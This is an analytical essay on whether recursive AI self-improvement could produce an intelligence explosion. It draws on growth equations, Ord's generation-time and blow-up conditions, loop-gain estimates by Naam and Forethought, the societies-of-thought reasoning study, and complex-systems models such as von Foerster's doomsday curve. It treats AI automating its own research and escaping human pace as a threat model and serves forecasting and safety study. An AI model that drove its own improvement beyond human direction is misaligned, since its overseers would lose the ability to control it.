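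Farrell and Shalizi developed the idea in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, starting from the ideas of Herbert Simon, who worked on both AI and the theory of organisations. Simon held that human rationality is bounded. The world is far more complex than anybody can take in, so people settle for good-enough solutions and build institutions that direct attention and divide the work.

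Those institutions rely on coarse-graining, which means summarizing a complex reality by keeping some features and dropping the rest. A price is one example, since a buyer can act on it without knowing how the product was made. Macaques do something similar when they exchange signals of submission. From these signals, the troop can judge roughly who would win a fight without remembering every past encounter.

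A summary always leaves out information, and the omission can favour one side. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

Farrell and Shalizi describe a language model as a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text. Developers train it to do well on average, which can make it worse at handling unusual cases. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 cases are ordinary and 50 are strange. One model gets 940 ordinary cases right and no strange ones. Another gets 890 ordinary cases and 40 strange ones right, for a total of 930. Training for average performance favours the first model, even though it fails whenever something new happens.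 Research depends on dealing with new things, so this could be a serious weakness in a machine that is supposed to invent its successor.

They also doubt that more intelligence would solve the hardest problems of organisation. Officials in the American Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. No calculation can settle such a choice, because the two aims have no common measure.

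This is a good argument against the hope that AI will make politics unnecessary, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion. AI research has clearer measures of success than public administration does. Simon's point was also about people, whose minds work with simplified summaries too, so the information lost in such summaries cannot limit machines to the human level. Farrell and Shalizi say that they are not trying to predict the future.

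### A plural explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict that intelligence will become radically more powerful, but they reject the idea that this will happen through one enormous mind improving itself. They count language, writing, law and bureaucracy as earlier intelligence explosions, each of which joined existing minds into a larger unit. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

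They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps on a user's behalf). An agent with a hard problem could split into copies, give each copy a part, and combine the results. A copy could then split its own part in the same way. Intelligence would then grow the way a city does. The authors therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They think agents will need well-defined roles like "judge" and "jury", which allow a courtroom to work whoever fills them.

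However, Evans and colleagues give no rates or dates, and they say that the explosion is in a sense already here. They use "explosion" to mean a change in how minds are organised, whereas in the takeoff scenario it means a change in speed. Their account is compatible with a society of agents becoming more complex over a century or over a weekend.

### The societies-of-thought study

Their main evidence about AI comes from an experiment that two of them helped run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer, and found that the working often reads like a conversation.

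The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another AI model then counted conversational behaviours in their working. On the same problems, after adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. Most of these behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

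None of this shows that conversation causes better reasoning, so the team intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, to find a feature that responds to exclamations such as "Oh!" in conversation. Amplifying this feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on 1,024 puzzles from the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

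Two other results from the same experiment make the doubling less striking. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, a small loss if conversation is what makes the model reason well. Amplifying randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy only about four percentage points more than amplifying random features of other kinds. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from one feature, which might work simply by making the model stop and check, since checking also increased a lot.

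The training experiments are better evidence. The team took a small model with 3 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and rewarded it only for correct, properly formatted answers to the puzzles. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and conversational behaviour increased although nobody had rewarded it. The team also prepared one version of the model with examples of dialogue and another with monologues, using the same problems and answers. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue version reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%.

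*A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a mostly favourable commentary, notes that the two versions finished almost level. In a second small model, however, the advantage lasted, with 40% against 18% after 150 steps. Preparation with dialogue also helped a model learn to spot false political headlines, but the team compared it with an unprepared model, so monologue might have helped as well. The commentary also warns that amplifying a feature cannot rule out a hidden process that produces both the conversation and the better answers.

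In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) raise doubts about the methods in general. They tested features that earlier methods had linked to reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of these features, depending on the set-up, became active when they inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. Kim and colleagues had chosen their feature as a marker of conversation, so the criticism does not invalidate their result, but it makes it riskier to infer a society from a feature that detects "Oh!".

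A deeper objection is that a model's written reasoning may not mean what it appears to mean. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, point out that a person says "aha" after a sudden change of mind, but when a model prints "aha", the only change in it is the extra word. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes experiments in which models did well even when their written reasoning was wrong, irrelevant or replaced by rows of dots. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some of the research critical of AI reasoning as a product of quirks in obsolete models. The experiments with dots do not explain why Kim's models learned faster from dialogue than from monologue, so the form of the text seems to matter at least during training.

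Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the models' reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. The newsletter Import AI (2026) went much further, taking the study as a sign that language models are "becoming alive". Evans and colleagues also overstate the evidence when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The interventions used small models on arithmetic puzzles and headlines, and the evidence for large models is correlational.

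### Whether large models are agents

James Evans co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the essay on the plural explosion, which are hard to reconcile. The paper compares language models with library catalogues and calls the talk of agents fundamentally misconceived, while the essay foresees a world in which most "socially intelligent minds" are not biological. The *Science* paper had already proposed letting different models debate one another, but as a way for people to make use of the variety in human culture. In the later essay, the agents divide up problems and hold offices. Farrell and Shalizi have stayed closer to the position of the *Science* paper, and write that existing AI, like a market or a bureaucracy, has nothing that could reasonably count as intentions.

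The *Science* paper's list of what agents do can be used to judge how well its description has lasted. By 2026 coding agents edit files, run programs and change course when a test fails, so they act on a changing environment and respond to evidence, though only inside a computer. They learn less durably than people because developers retrain the largest models only at long intervals, although an agent can keep notes. They do worst on the last item on the list, because people were still choosing the research goals at the leading laboratories in August.

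The idea that a model is a summary of human text has also become harder to defend. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in one attempt. A defender of the *Science* paper could answer that the model found a new way to connect pieces of mathematicians' existing work, as the paper predicted large models would do. According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati similarly thinks that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, and stitch together answers that a checker can then verify.

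This defence works less well for the training method. When Kim's small model went from solving almost no puzzles to solving 58%, the new information came from whether its arithmetic was right, not from human text. The more companies train models this way, the less the models' abilities depend on what people have already written. "Cultural technology" still describes well where most of a model's knowledge comes from and how it changes the institutions that use it, but the term is a poor guide to how capable models can become.

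### A research culture made of copies

If human power comes from culture, as the collective view holds, AI systems might form a much faster culture of their own. Every human spends decades learning what others already know, whereas software can copy it. People also exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing. Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI reply is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, because thousands of people cannot usefully divide up a single move as they can a scientific field. But groups of people do waste much of their combined ability, and groups of machines might waste less.

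There is some evidence that copies of a language model can help one another. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues in which several copies proposed answers, criticised each other's reasoning over several rounds, and made fewer errors in mathematics and on factual questions. A model that reviews its own work can become increasingly confident in a mistake, and a second agent can push it in another direction.

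However, copies tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their judgments helps less. If three independent researchers are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is right only 70% of the time, however many researchers vote. Real copies fall between these extremes. Developers could make them more varied by training them differently or giving them different information, and Kim's study suggests that even one model can produce some variety by itself. Nobody knows whether that variety would be enough to replace the disagreements of a scientific community.

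A research culture also needs ways of deciding which results to trust. People took centuries to develop journals and peer review, and Farrell and colleagues stress that it took sustained effort to create the institutions that keep earlier technologies in check. AI agents could start from existing practices and try variations quickly, but they would still need a way to tell whether a variation had improved their research or only made them agree more.

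If those problems can be solved, an intelligence explosion could still happen on the collective view, but in a collective system rather than a single agent. Yudkowsky says it makes little practical difference whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, as long as it pursues goals coherently. Chollet's argument holds only if the society that improves AI must keep depending on things that nobody can copy or speed up, such as human judgement, laboratories and computer chips. Yudkowsky allows for some of this dependence. He guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster would make progress only fifty times faster, partly because they would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

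## How a self-improvement loop speeds up or dies out

Many technologies show weak recursion, meaning that they are important inputs to making more or better versions of themselves. Smiths used iron tools to make more and better iron, railways carried the rails for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. These technologies changed the world, but none led to runaway improvement. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which no technology has yet done.

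Whether a self-improvement loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Even strong recursion would not guarantee an explosion, because a loop can run without people and still slow down. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks runaway growth would also require accelerating returns. Conversely, a laboratory where people still make the decisions could move faster with each new model.

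### The growth equation

A simple equation describes the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k sets the pace, and r is the returns exponent. If r = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress. If r is above 1, the speed more than doubles, and if r is between 0 and 1, the speed rises but less than doubles. If r = 0, capability has no effect on speed and growth follows a straight line, as in Benthall's example of rising recalcitrance. If r is below 0, progress slows as capability grows.

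When capability starts at 1, the solution is A = e^(kt) for r = 1, and for any other r it is

A = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1 − r))

With k = 0.7 a year, capability is (1 + 0.14t)^5 for r = 0.8 and 1/(1 − 0.14t)^5 for r = 1.2. The table shows capability in the three cases.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 33 | 412 |
| 6 | 21 | 67 | 9,537 |
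| 7.1 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After about 7.1 years, 0.14t reaches 1. The formula for r = 0.8 then gives 2^5, or 32, while the one for r = 1.2 divides by zero. The formula for r = 1.2 therefore has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a definite date.

Doubling times show the difference more clearly. With r = 1, every doubling takes about a year. With r = 1.2, the first takes 0.92 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7.1 years. With r = 0.8, the first takes 1.06 years and each later one takes 15% longer. *the ai explosion might never happen* calls this slowdown on a fixed amount of hardware a "software fizzle". Capability keeps rising in a fizzle, but its percentage growth rate falls.

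After one year, the fastest case is only about 10% ahead of the slowest, so a measurement with an error of that size could not show whether the loop was speeding up or dying out.

Feedback can also be much weaker than in any of these cases. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) disputes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. According to the post, machine design plausibly resembles chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The mathematical example is enough to refute "unquestionably", though the comparison with chess is only a judgement.

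*The Singularity is not coming*, an essay on Chollet's website, proposes an even more pessimistic model, in which a self-improving AI soon stagnates unless its computing resources grow exponentially. Even with that growth, it may make only linear progress.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent combines two effects that economists usually separate. Charles Jones did so in a 1995 model of economic growth, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes as

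dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in one another's way or duplicating work. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The positive exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.3, doubling the level of technology lowers its percentage growth rate by 19% for the same number of researchers.

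With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones explains past growth by arguing that better technology let the population grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much more directly. Let A now stand for an AI's computational efficiency, the amount of research labour it provides per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. Total research labour is then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

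dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. The loop runs away if λ is larger than β, that is, if doubling the research labour speeds up progress more than harder ideas slow it down. With λ = 0.5, r is 1.2 when β = 0.3 (the explosion in the table) and 0.8 when β = 0.7 (the fizzle).

The equation also separates k from r, which arguments about takeoff often mix up. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who estimates that an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a human one. Today's AI systems, he says, already work about ten times as fast as people and don't need nights or weekends off. Multiplying research labour by 50 would make k about seven times as large if λ = 0.5, but it wouldn't change r.

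When r = 0.8, a sevenfold k would still compress the 32-fold gain into about a year. Capability would then grow between seven- and eightfold in the second year and about fourfold in the third. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out a runaway loop, but not a burst of very rapid progress when AI takes over the research.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He replaces it with any function f(A) that stays positive, so that dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long capability would take to reach infinity. Passing through each small step takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the speed, so the total is

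t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the total is 1 unit. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes 0.69 units, so the total is infinite.

The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. If A starts at 2, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. The doublings keep getting shorter, but not quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, so capability is finite at every date. It reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

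Ord thinks such growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one benefits slightly from having more colleagues, so that individual output rises with the logarithm of the total. He admits that only a narrow range of functions produces this growth. If ideas also get harder to find, the function could easily fall outside that range.

His analysis partly answers Walsh's complaint that the shape of growth depends on the measure. If a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so choosing a linear or logarithmic scale doesn't affect whether there is a singularity.

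If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its failures goes to infinity, while its success rate only reaches its ceiling of 100%. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, could go to infinity in the same way. A system could have an infinite time horizon on routine computer work and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

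### Why the generation time has to shrink

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building a better successor before that successor can start work. Ord uses "generation time", a term from the study of populations and epidemics, to mean the time one full turn of the loop takes.

Suppose each generation of a self-improving system raises its capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, the next four generations reach 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If every generation takes a year, capability is enormous after four years but remains finite at any later date. If the system instead improves continuously under the same rule, capability reaches infinity after one year. With a fixed generation time, no rule for improvement can produce a singularity, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period.

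In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described how shorter generations could speed up self-improvement. Suppose AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. But the total time is finite only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If they were two years, then one, then two-thirds, then half, and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

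Ord proves that a stepwise loop can reach a singularity only if infinitely many turns fit into a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition. A loop that meets it can reach a singularity with modest gains, such as adding 1 to capability at every turn.

He thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements, such as changing the instructions and tools around a model, take seconds, but they are a small part of what makes an AI better at research. Better ways of training the model itself take months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making process could take decades.

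Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to pass through several phases. Progress would begin at the exponential rate that human research sustains. As AI did more of the work, generations would get shorter and growth would become faster than exponential. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then slow as the system approached some ceiling. This sequence assumes that each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor, and Ord notes that other patterns are possible.

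The ceiling could be far below perfect intelligence. The best possible neural network might be much worse than the best possible program running on the same computer, and the best silicon chip might be far below what physics allows. Training data may also lack information that nobody has written down. Progress could stop earlier still because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. But if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a curve that heads towards infinity could describe most of the growth very well.

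Ord's result is a strong objection to a literal singularity, but fast takeoff doesn't require one. Suppose superintelligence is ten generations away. If each takes six months, the transition lasts five years, and if each takes one month, it lasts ten months. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of human research into every year, with many of the same dangers. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

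### Loop gain and Naam's estimate

Loop gain measures how much of an improvement comes back after one turn. Suppose that human engineers make an AI 10% better, and that the better AI then finds a further improvement g times as large. That improvement leads to another, and the total is

10% × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 10%/(1 − g)

This formula holds only if the gain g is below 1, because at 1 or more the sum has no limit. With a gain of 0.2, the original 10% becomes 12.5%, with 0.5 it becomes 20%, and with 0.9 it becomes 100%. Feedback between a microphone and a nearby loudspeaker behaves similarly: below the threshold it makes the sound a little louder, and above it the sound builds into a howl.

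John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, suggested a related threshold for machines that build machines. Below a "critical size" of complexity, each machine can make only simpler ones, and above it, the process can become explosive. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) quote this idea in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They think an AI would cross the equivalent threshold if it had a sufficiently complete description of itself and could use it to make changes.

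In their view, present systems remain below it. Self-Refine has a language model criticise and revise its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Many of these experiments revise answers or instructions while the model itself stays the same, so they are weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly, even if a loop that trains new models would not.

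In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam concludes that the larger loop is also too weak, estimating that it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If a self-sustaining loop has a gain of 1, the present gain is between 0.1 and 0.2. A 10% improvement would then grow to between 11.1% and 12.5%, which is useful but far short of an explosion.

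Part of Naam's case rests on figures from OpenAI. His later post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that the company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per researcher, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is almost seven doublings in token use for about two-thirds of a doubling in experiments, or roughly 0.1 of a doubling in experiments for each doubling in token use.

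The figures show that more AI activity does not translate directly into more research, but they are a poor measure of the whole loop. Better tools might let a researcher run more informative experiments, not just more of them, and the number of experiments also depends on how much computing power the company sets aside for them. People also still directed the work, so their time may have limited what the extra activity could achieve.

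Naam calls his calibration tentative, says better data is needed, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate is most useful as a description of the loop today. The gain if AI did all the research is much less certain.

### What the estimates for AI software imply

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argue that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, fully automating AI R&D could produce a loop that speeds up despite diminishing returns.

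Their argument uses a different number, which many papers confusingly also call r. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes it as how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Calling it ρ is clearer. In Jones's model ρ = λ/β, so it passes 1 at the same point as the returns exponent r, but the two numbers usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, r is 1.2 and ρ is about 1.7. Comparing one paper's r with another's can therefore mislead.

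When AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, ρ is also the loop gain, because one doubling of software efficiency doubles the research labour, which eventually produces ρ further doublings. Forethought's view that the returns may be above 1 and Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 could both be right about different stages of automation. If AI supplies a share s of research labour, a 1% improvement in AI raises total labour by s%, and the gain is sρ. With s = 0.1 and ρ = 1.5, the gain is 0.15, which is within Naam's range, and it would rise to 1.5 after full automation.

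This calculation is only illustrative, since nobody has established either number. Davidson and Thomas Houlden have modelled this mixture of human and AI labour, with the AI share rising as the systems become more efficient. Naam rejects the optimistic reading because he thinks diminishing returns would keep the loop too weak even if AI did all the research and coding. He is right that automation doesn't abolish diminishing returns, but it could still raise the gain by removing people from the loop.

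ρ is hard to estimate from history because it is hard to decide what counts as research effort. If software efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, ρ would be 1.5. But researchers also had more computing power for experiments over the same years, and some of the progress must be due to that. If counting computing power as effort raises the growth in effort from two doublings to three, ρ falls to 1, which is right on the threshold for an explosion.

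*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and found that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This is some evidence for the sceptics because it makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. It means that β is above 0, which Jones's model already assumes, whereas a fizzle requires β to be larger than λ.

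Much therefore depends on λ, and assumptions about it vary widely. Naam says that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to λ = 1. He also reports that Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This implies a λ of about 1.4, which is above the maximum of 1 in Jones's model and would require extra researchers to help one another more than they get in one another's way.

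Naam thinks experiments with groups of AI agents suggest the opposite. In the clearest results, the ability to solve hard problems rises at best with the logarithm of the number of agents, so each tenfold increase in agents brings the same small gain. He argues that a loop with such returns cannot sustain itself if every doubling of software efficiency also requires a fixed percentage more research than the last. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly expects that adding agents and computing power will bring more repetition and loss.

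The mathematics in Naam's argument is sound, but adding agents to one hard problem is different from adding them to a whole research field. Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, and AI research contains many problems that teams can work on separately. But if progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, as he believes, a million agents might spend most of their time on work that makes little difference. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which shows that a large group can succeed at something very hard. Estimating λ, however, requires knowing how much worse 1,000 agents would have done, and the result doesn't show that.

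Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, anticipated much of this dispute. He treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open question and proposed that each side write down its curves so they could be checked against history. Researchers have now written down many such curves, but Ord's analysis shows that a short stretch of history settles little. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth equation would suggest a singularity. Yet growth rates could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without producing one. An exponent above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but only within the range of capability where researchers have measured it.

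## Complex-systems models that predict runaway growth

Some of the best-known models of explosive growth come from complex-systems research, the critics' own field. Researchers studying populations, cities and technology have published equations that reach infinity at a specific date. Several of these equations fit centuries of data, but one of the dates has already passed.

### The doomsday equation

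In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, they reasoned, a larger population means more competition and slower growth. Humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at surviving and grow faster. Their best fit was

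N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve is a solution of the growth equation with a returns exponent of about 2.

The exact date was a joke, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. But the curve typically came within 7% of the population estimates. The team calculated that Napoleon, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

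| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

When the date arrived, a little over eight billion people were alive. For decades, though, the forecast had looked too cautious. Stuart Umpleby, who lists the follow-ups on his website, includes one from *Science* in 1987 with the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead in 1994, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

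By then population growth had been off the trend for about twenty years. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by 1.7% a year, while the formula predicted 2.2%. The total stayed above the curve only because growth in the 1960s had been unusually fast. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether a process is still accelerating than the level, which can match the forecast long after the acceleration has stopped.

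The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why population might have followed such a curve. More people produced more ideas, and for most of history the resulting technology led to larger populations instead of higher incomes. Jones's model of growth also relies on this feedback.

The second link failed because, once incomes had risen well above subsistence, families that grew richer had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In most countries, birth rates fell long before food or space ran out, and without governments holding families to just over two children, as von Foerster had thought they would have to.

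### A singularity as a change of regime

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Johansen and Sornette extended von Foerster's forty-year-old method to world output and to stock indices, including the Dow Jones back to 1790. All of them had grown faster than exponentially. Fitting a simple curve gave a singularity in 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow Jones. Johansen and Sornette then added waves that come faster as the singularity approaches, each peaking about 2.8 times closer to it than the last. If one wave peaks 280 years before the singularity, the next two peak 100 and 36 years before it. Adding the waves moved the dates to 2056 and 2053, and their final estimate was 2052, give or take ten years.

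They interpret a singularity in a model as a sign that growth will soon change abruptly to a different kind, not that anything will become infinite. They compare this to a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster until friction suddenly stops it. They think the slowdown in population growth since 1970 is the beginning of this change.

That reading is hard to refute, because both acceleration and slowdown count as evidence for it. The stock market is a clearer test. Their curve put the Dow Jones at 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, slightly late, but it began 2026 at less than half the predicted level.

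The mathematics of these models is more useful than the dates they predict. It shows that several quantities can reach a singularity together even when none of them would alone. Suppose the growth of technology depends on existing technology with an exponent of 0.6 and on capital, such as laboratories and machines, also with an exponent of 0.6. Neither exponent is above 1, so neither could produce a singularity by itself. But better technology raises output, part of which pays for more capital. With a fixed population, a singularity occurs when the two exponents add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.2.

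Even if AI software could not sustain its own improvement on fixed hardware, growth could still run away if better AI brought in revenue to buy more chips, which would improve AI further. This possibility weakens one argument against an intelligence explosion, because estimates of whether AI software can sustain its own improvement usually hold the amount of hardware fixed.

### Cities that must innovate ever faster

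The physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues found a similar pattern in cities, partly through work at the Santa Fe Institute. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared hundreds of cities using the formula Y = cN^b. N is a city's population, Y is the quantity of something the city has or produces, c is a constant, and b determines how Y changes with population. For petrol stations in the United States, b is 0.77, so a city twice as large has only 1.7 times as many. For wages b is 1.12, and for new patents it is 1.27, so doubling the population multiplies patents by 2.4. Social activity therefore grows faster than population, which the researchers call superlinear scaling.

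They then asked what happens if a city spends its output on upkeep and growth. If each resident costs R a year to maintain and each new one costs E to add, then

dN/dt = (c/E)N^b − (R/E)N

If b is below 1, upkeep eventually uses up all resources and growth stops, as it does in animals. If b is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If b is above 1 and the city starts out large enough, its population would become infinite at a definite date. But resources run out first, so the city stagnates and then collapses unless a major innovation starts a new cycle of growth.

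Each cycle has to be shorter than the last, because larger cities approach the singularity faster. With b = 1.2, a city that needs a major innovation every 30 years at one million people needs one every 19 years at ten million. New York's population history shows bursts of accelerating growth at shrinking intervals. According to the Santa Fe Institute, West concluded that growth would eventually require the equivalent of an industrial revolution every year, which he called obviously unsustainable.

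Proponents of fast takeoff could use half of this argument, because if a community of AI researchers worked like a city, doubling its size would more than double its output. The 2.4-fold rise in patents when a city doubles in size is close to the 2.6-fold gain in software progress that Alan Chan and colleagues assume from doubling research labour.

But the evidence from cities is weaker than it looks. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), Cosma Shalizi, who also disputes the usual picture of superintelligence, reanalysed economic output in 366 American metropolitan areas. He found that the formula accounts for 96% of the variation in total output, but it would account for 94% even if size had no effect on output per person, because more people produce more. The formula accounts for 24% of the variation in output per person.

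Two other curves fit the same data about equally well. In one, output per person rises with the logarithm of population, so total output grows as N log N. Ord used this function to show that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. In the other, output per person levels off in large cities, which would make long-run growth only exponential. The American data are therefore not enough to determine whether the growth equation leads to a singularity.

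Shalizi also found that city size made no detectable difference once he accounted for how much each city depended on finance, information technology, professional services and company management. Big cities may be richer because specialists cluster there rather than because of their size. He lacked the data to check patents. In England and Wales, income rises only in proportion to population, according to *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017). A review of the field, *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024), concludes that researchers have not produced the promised unified theory of cities.

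### New things from combinations of old ones

Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible starts from the idea that inventors make new things out of things that already exist. The aeroplane, for example, combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. Each invention can then become part of later ones. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study the mathematics of this process. In its simplest form the equation is

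M(next) = M(1 − μ) + α(2^M − M − 1)

M is the number of things that exist, μ is the share that disappears at each step, and α is the share of possible combinations that someone turns into something new. The expression in the second bracket is the number of ways to choose two or more of the M things.

If nothing disappears and every combination works, two things can combine in one way, for a total of three. Those three can form three pairs and one trio, bringing the total to seven. Seven things have 120 combinations, which raises the total to 127, and the next step raises it to about 10^38.

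If only one combination in a hundred works, growth starts very slowly. The third thing takes about 52 steps to appear, the fourth another 16 and the fifth about 7 more. By step 85 there are more than ten billion things. Losing old things prevents this only if they disappear quickly enough at the start, in which case everything dies out. If they disappear slightly more slowly, the explosion is only delayed.

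In another version, inventors also improve individual things without combining them. Growth is then exponential for a long time, until combinations suddenly become the main source of growth. Cortês and colleagues stress that the exponential phase gives essentially no warning of this shift. If AI progress worked like this, years of steady growth would not rule out an explosion.

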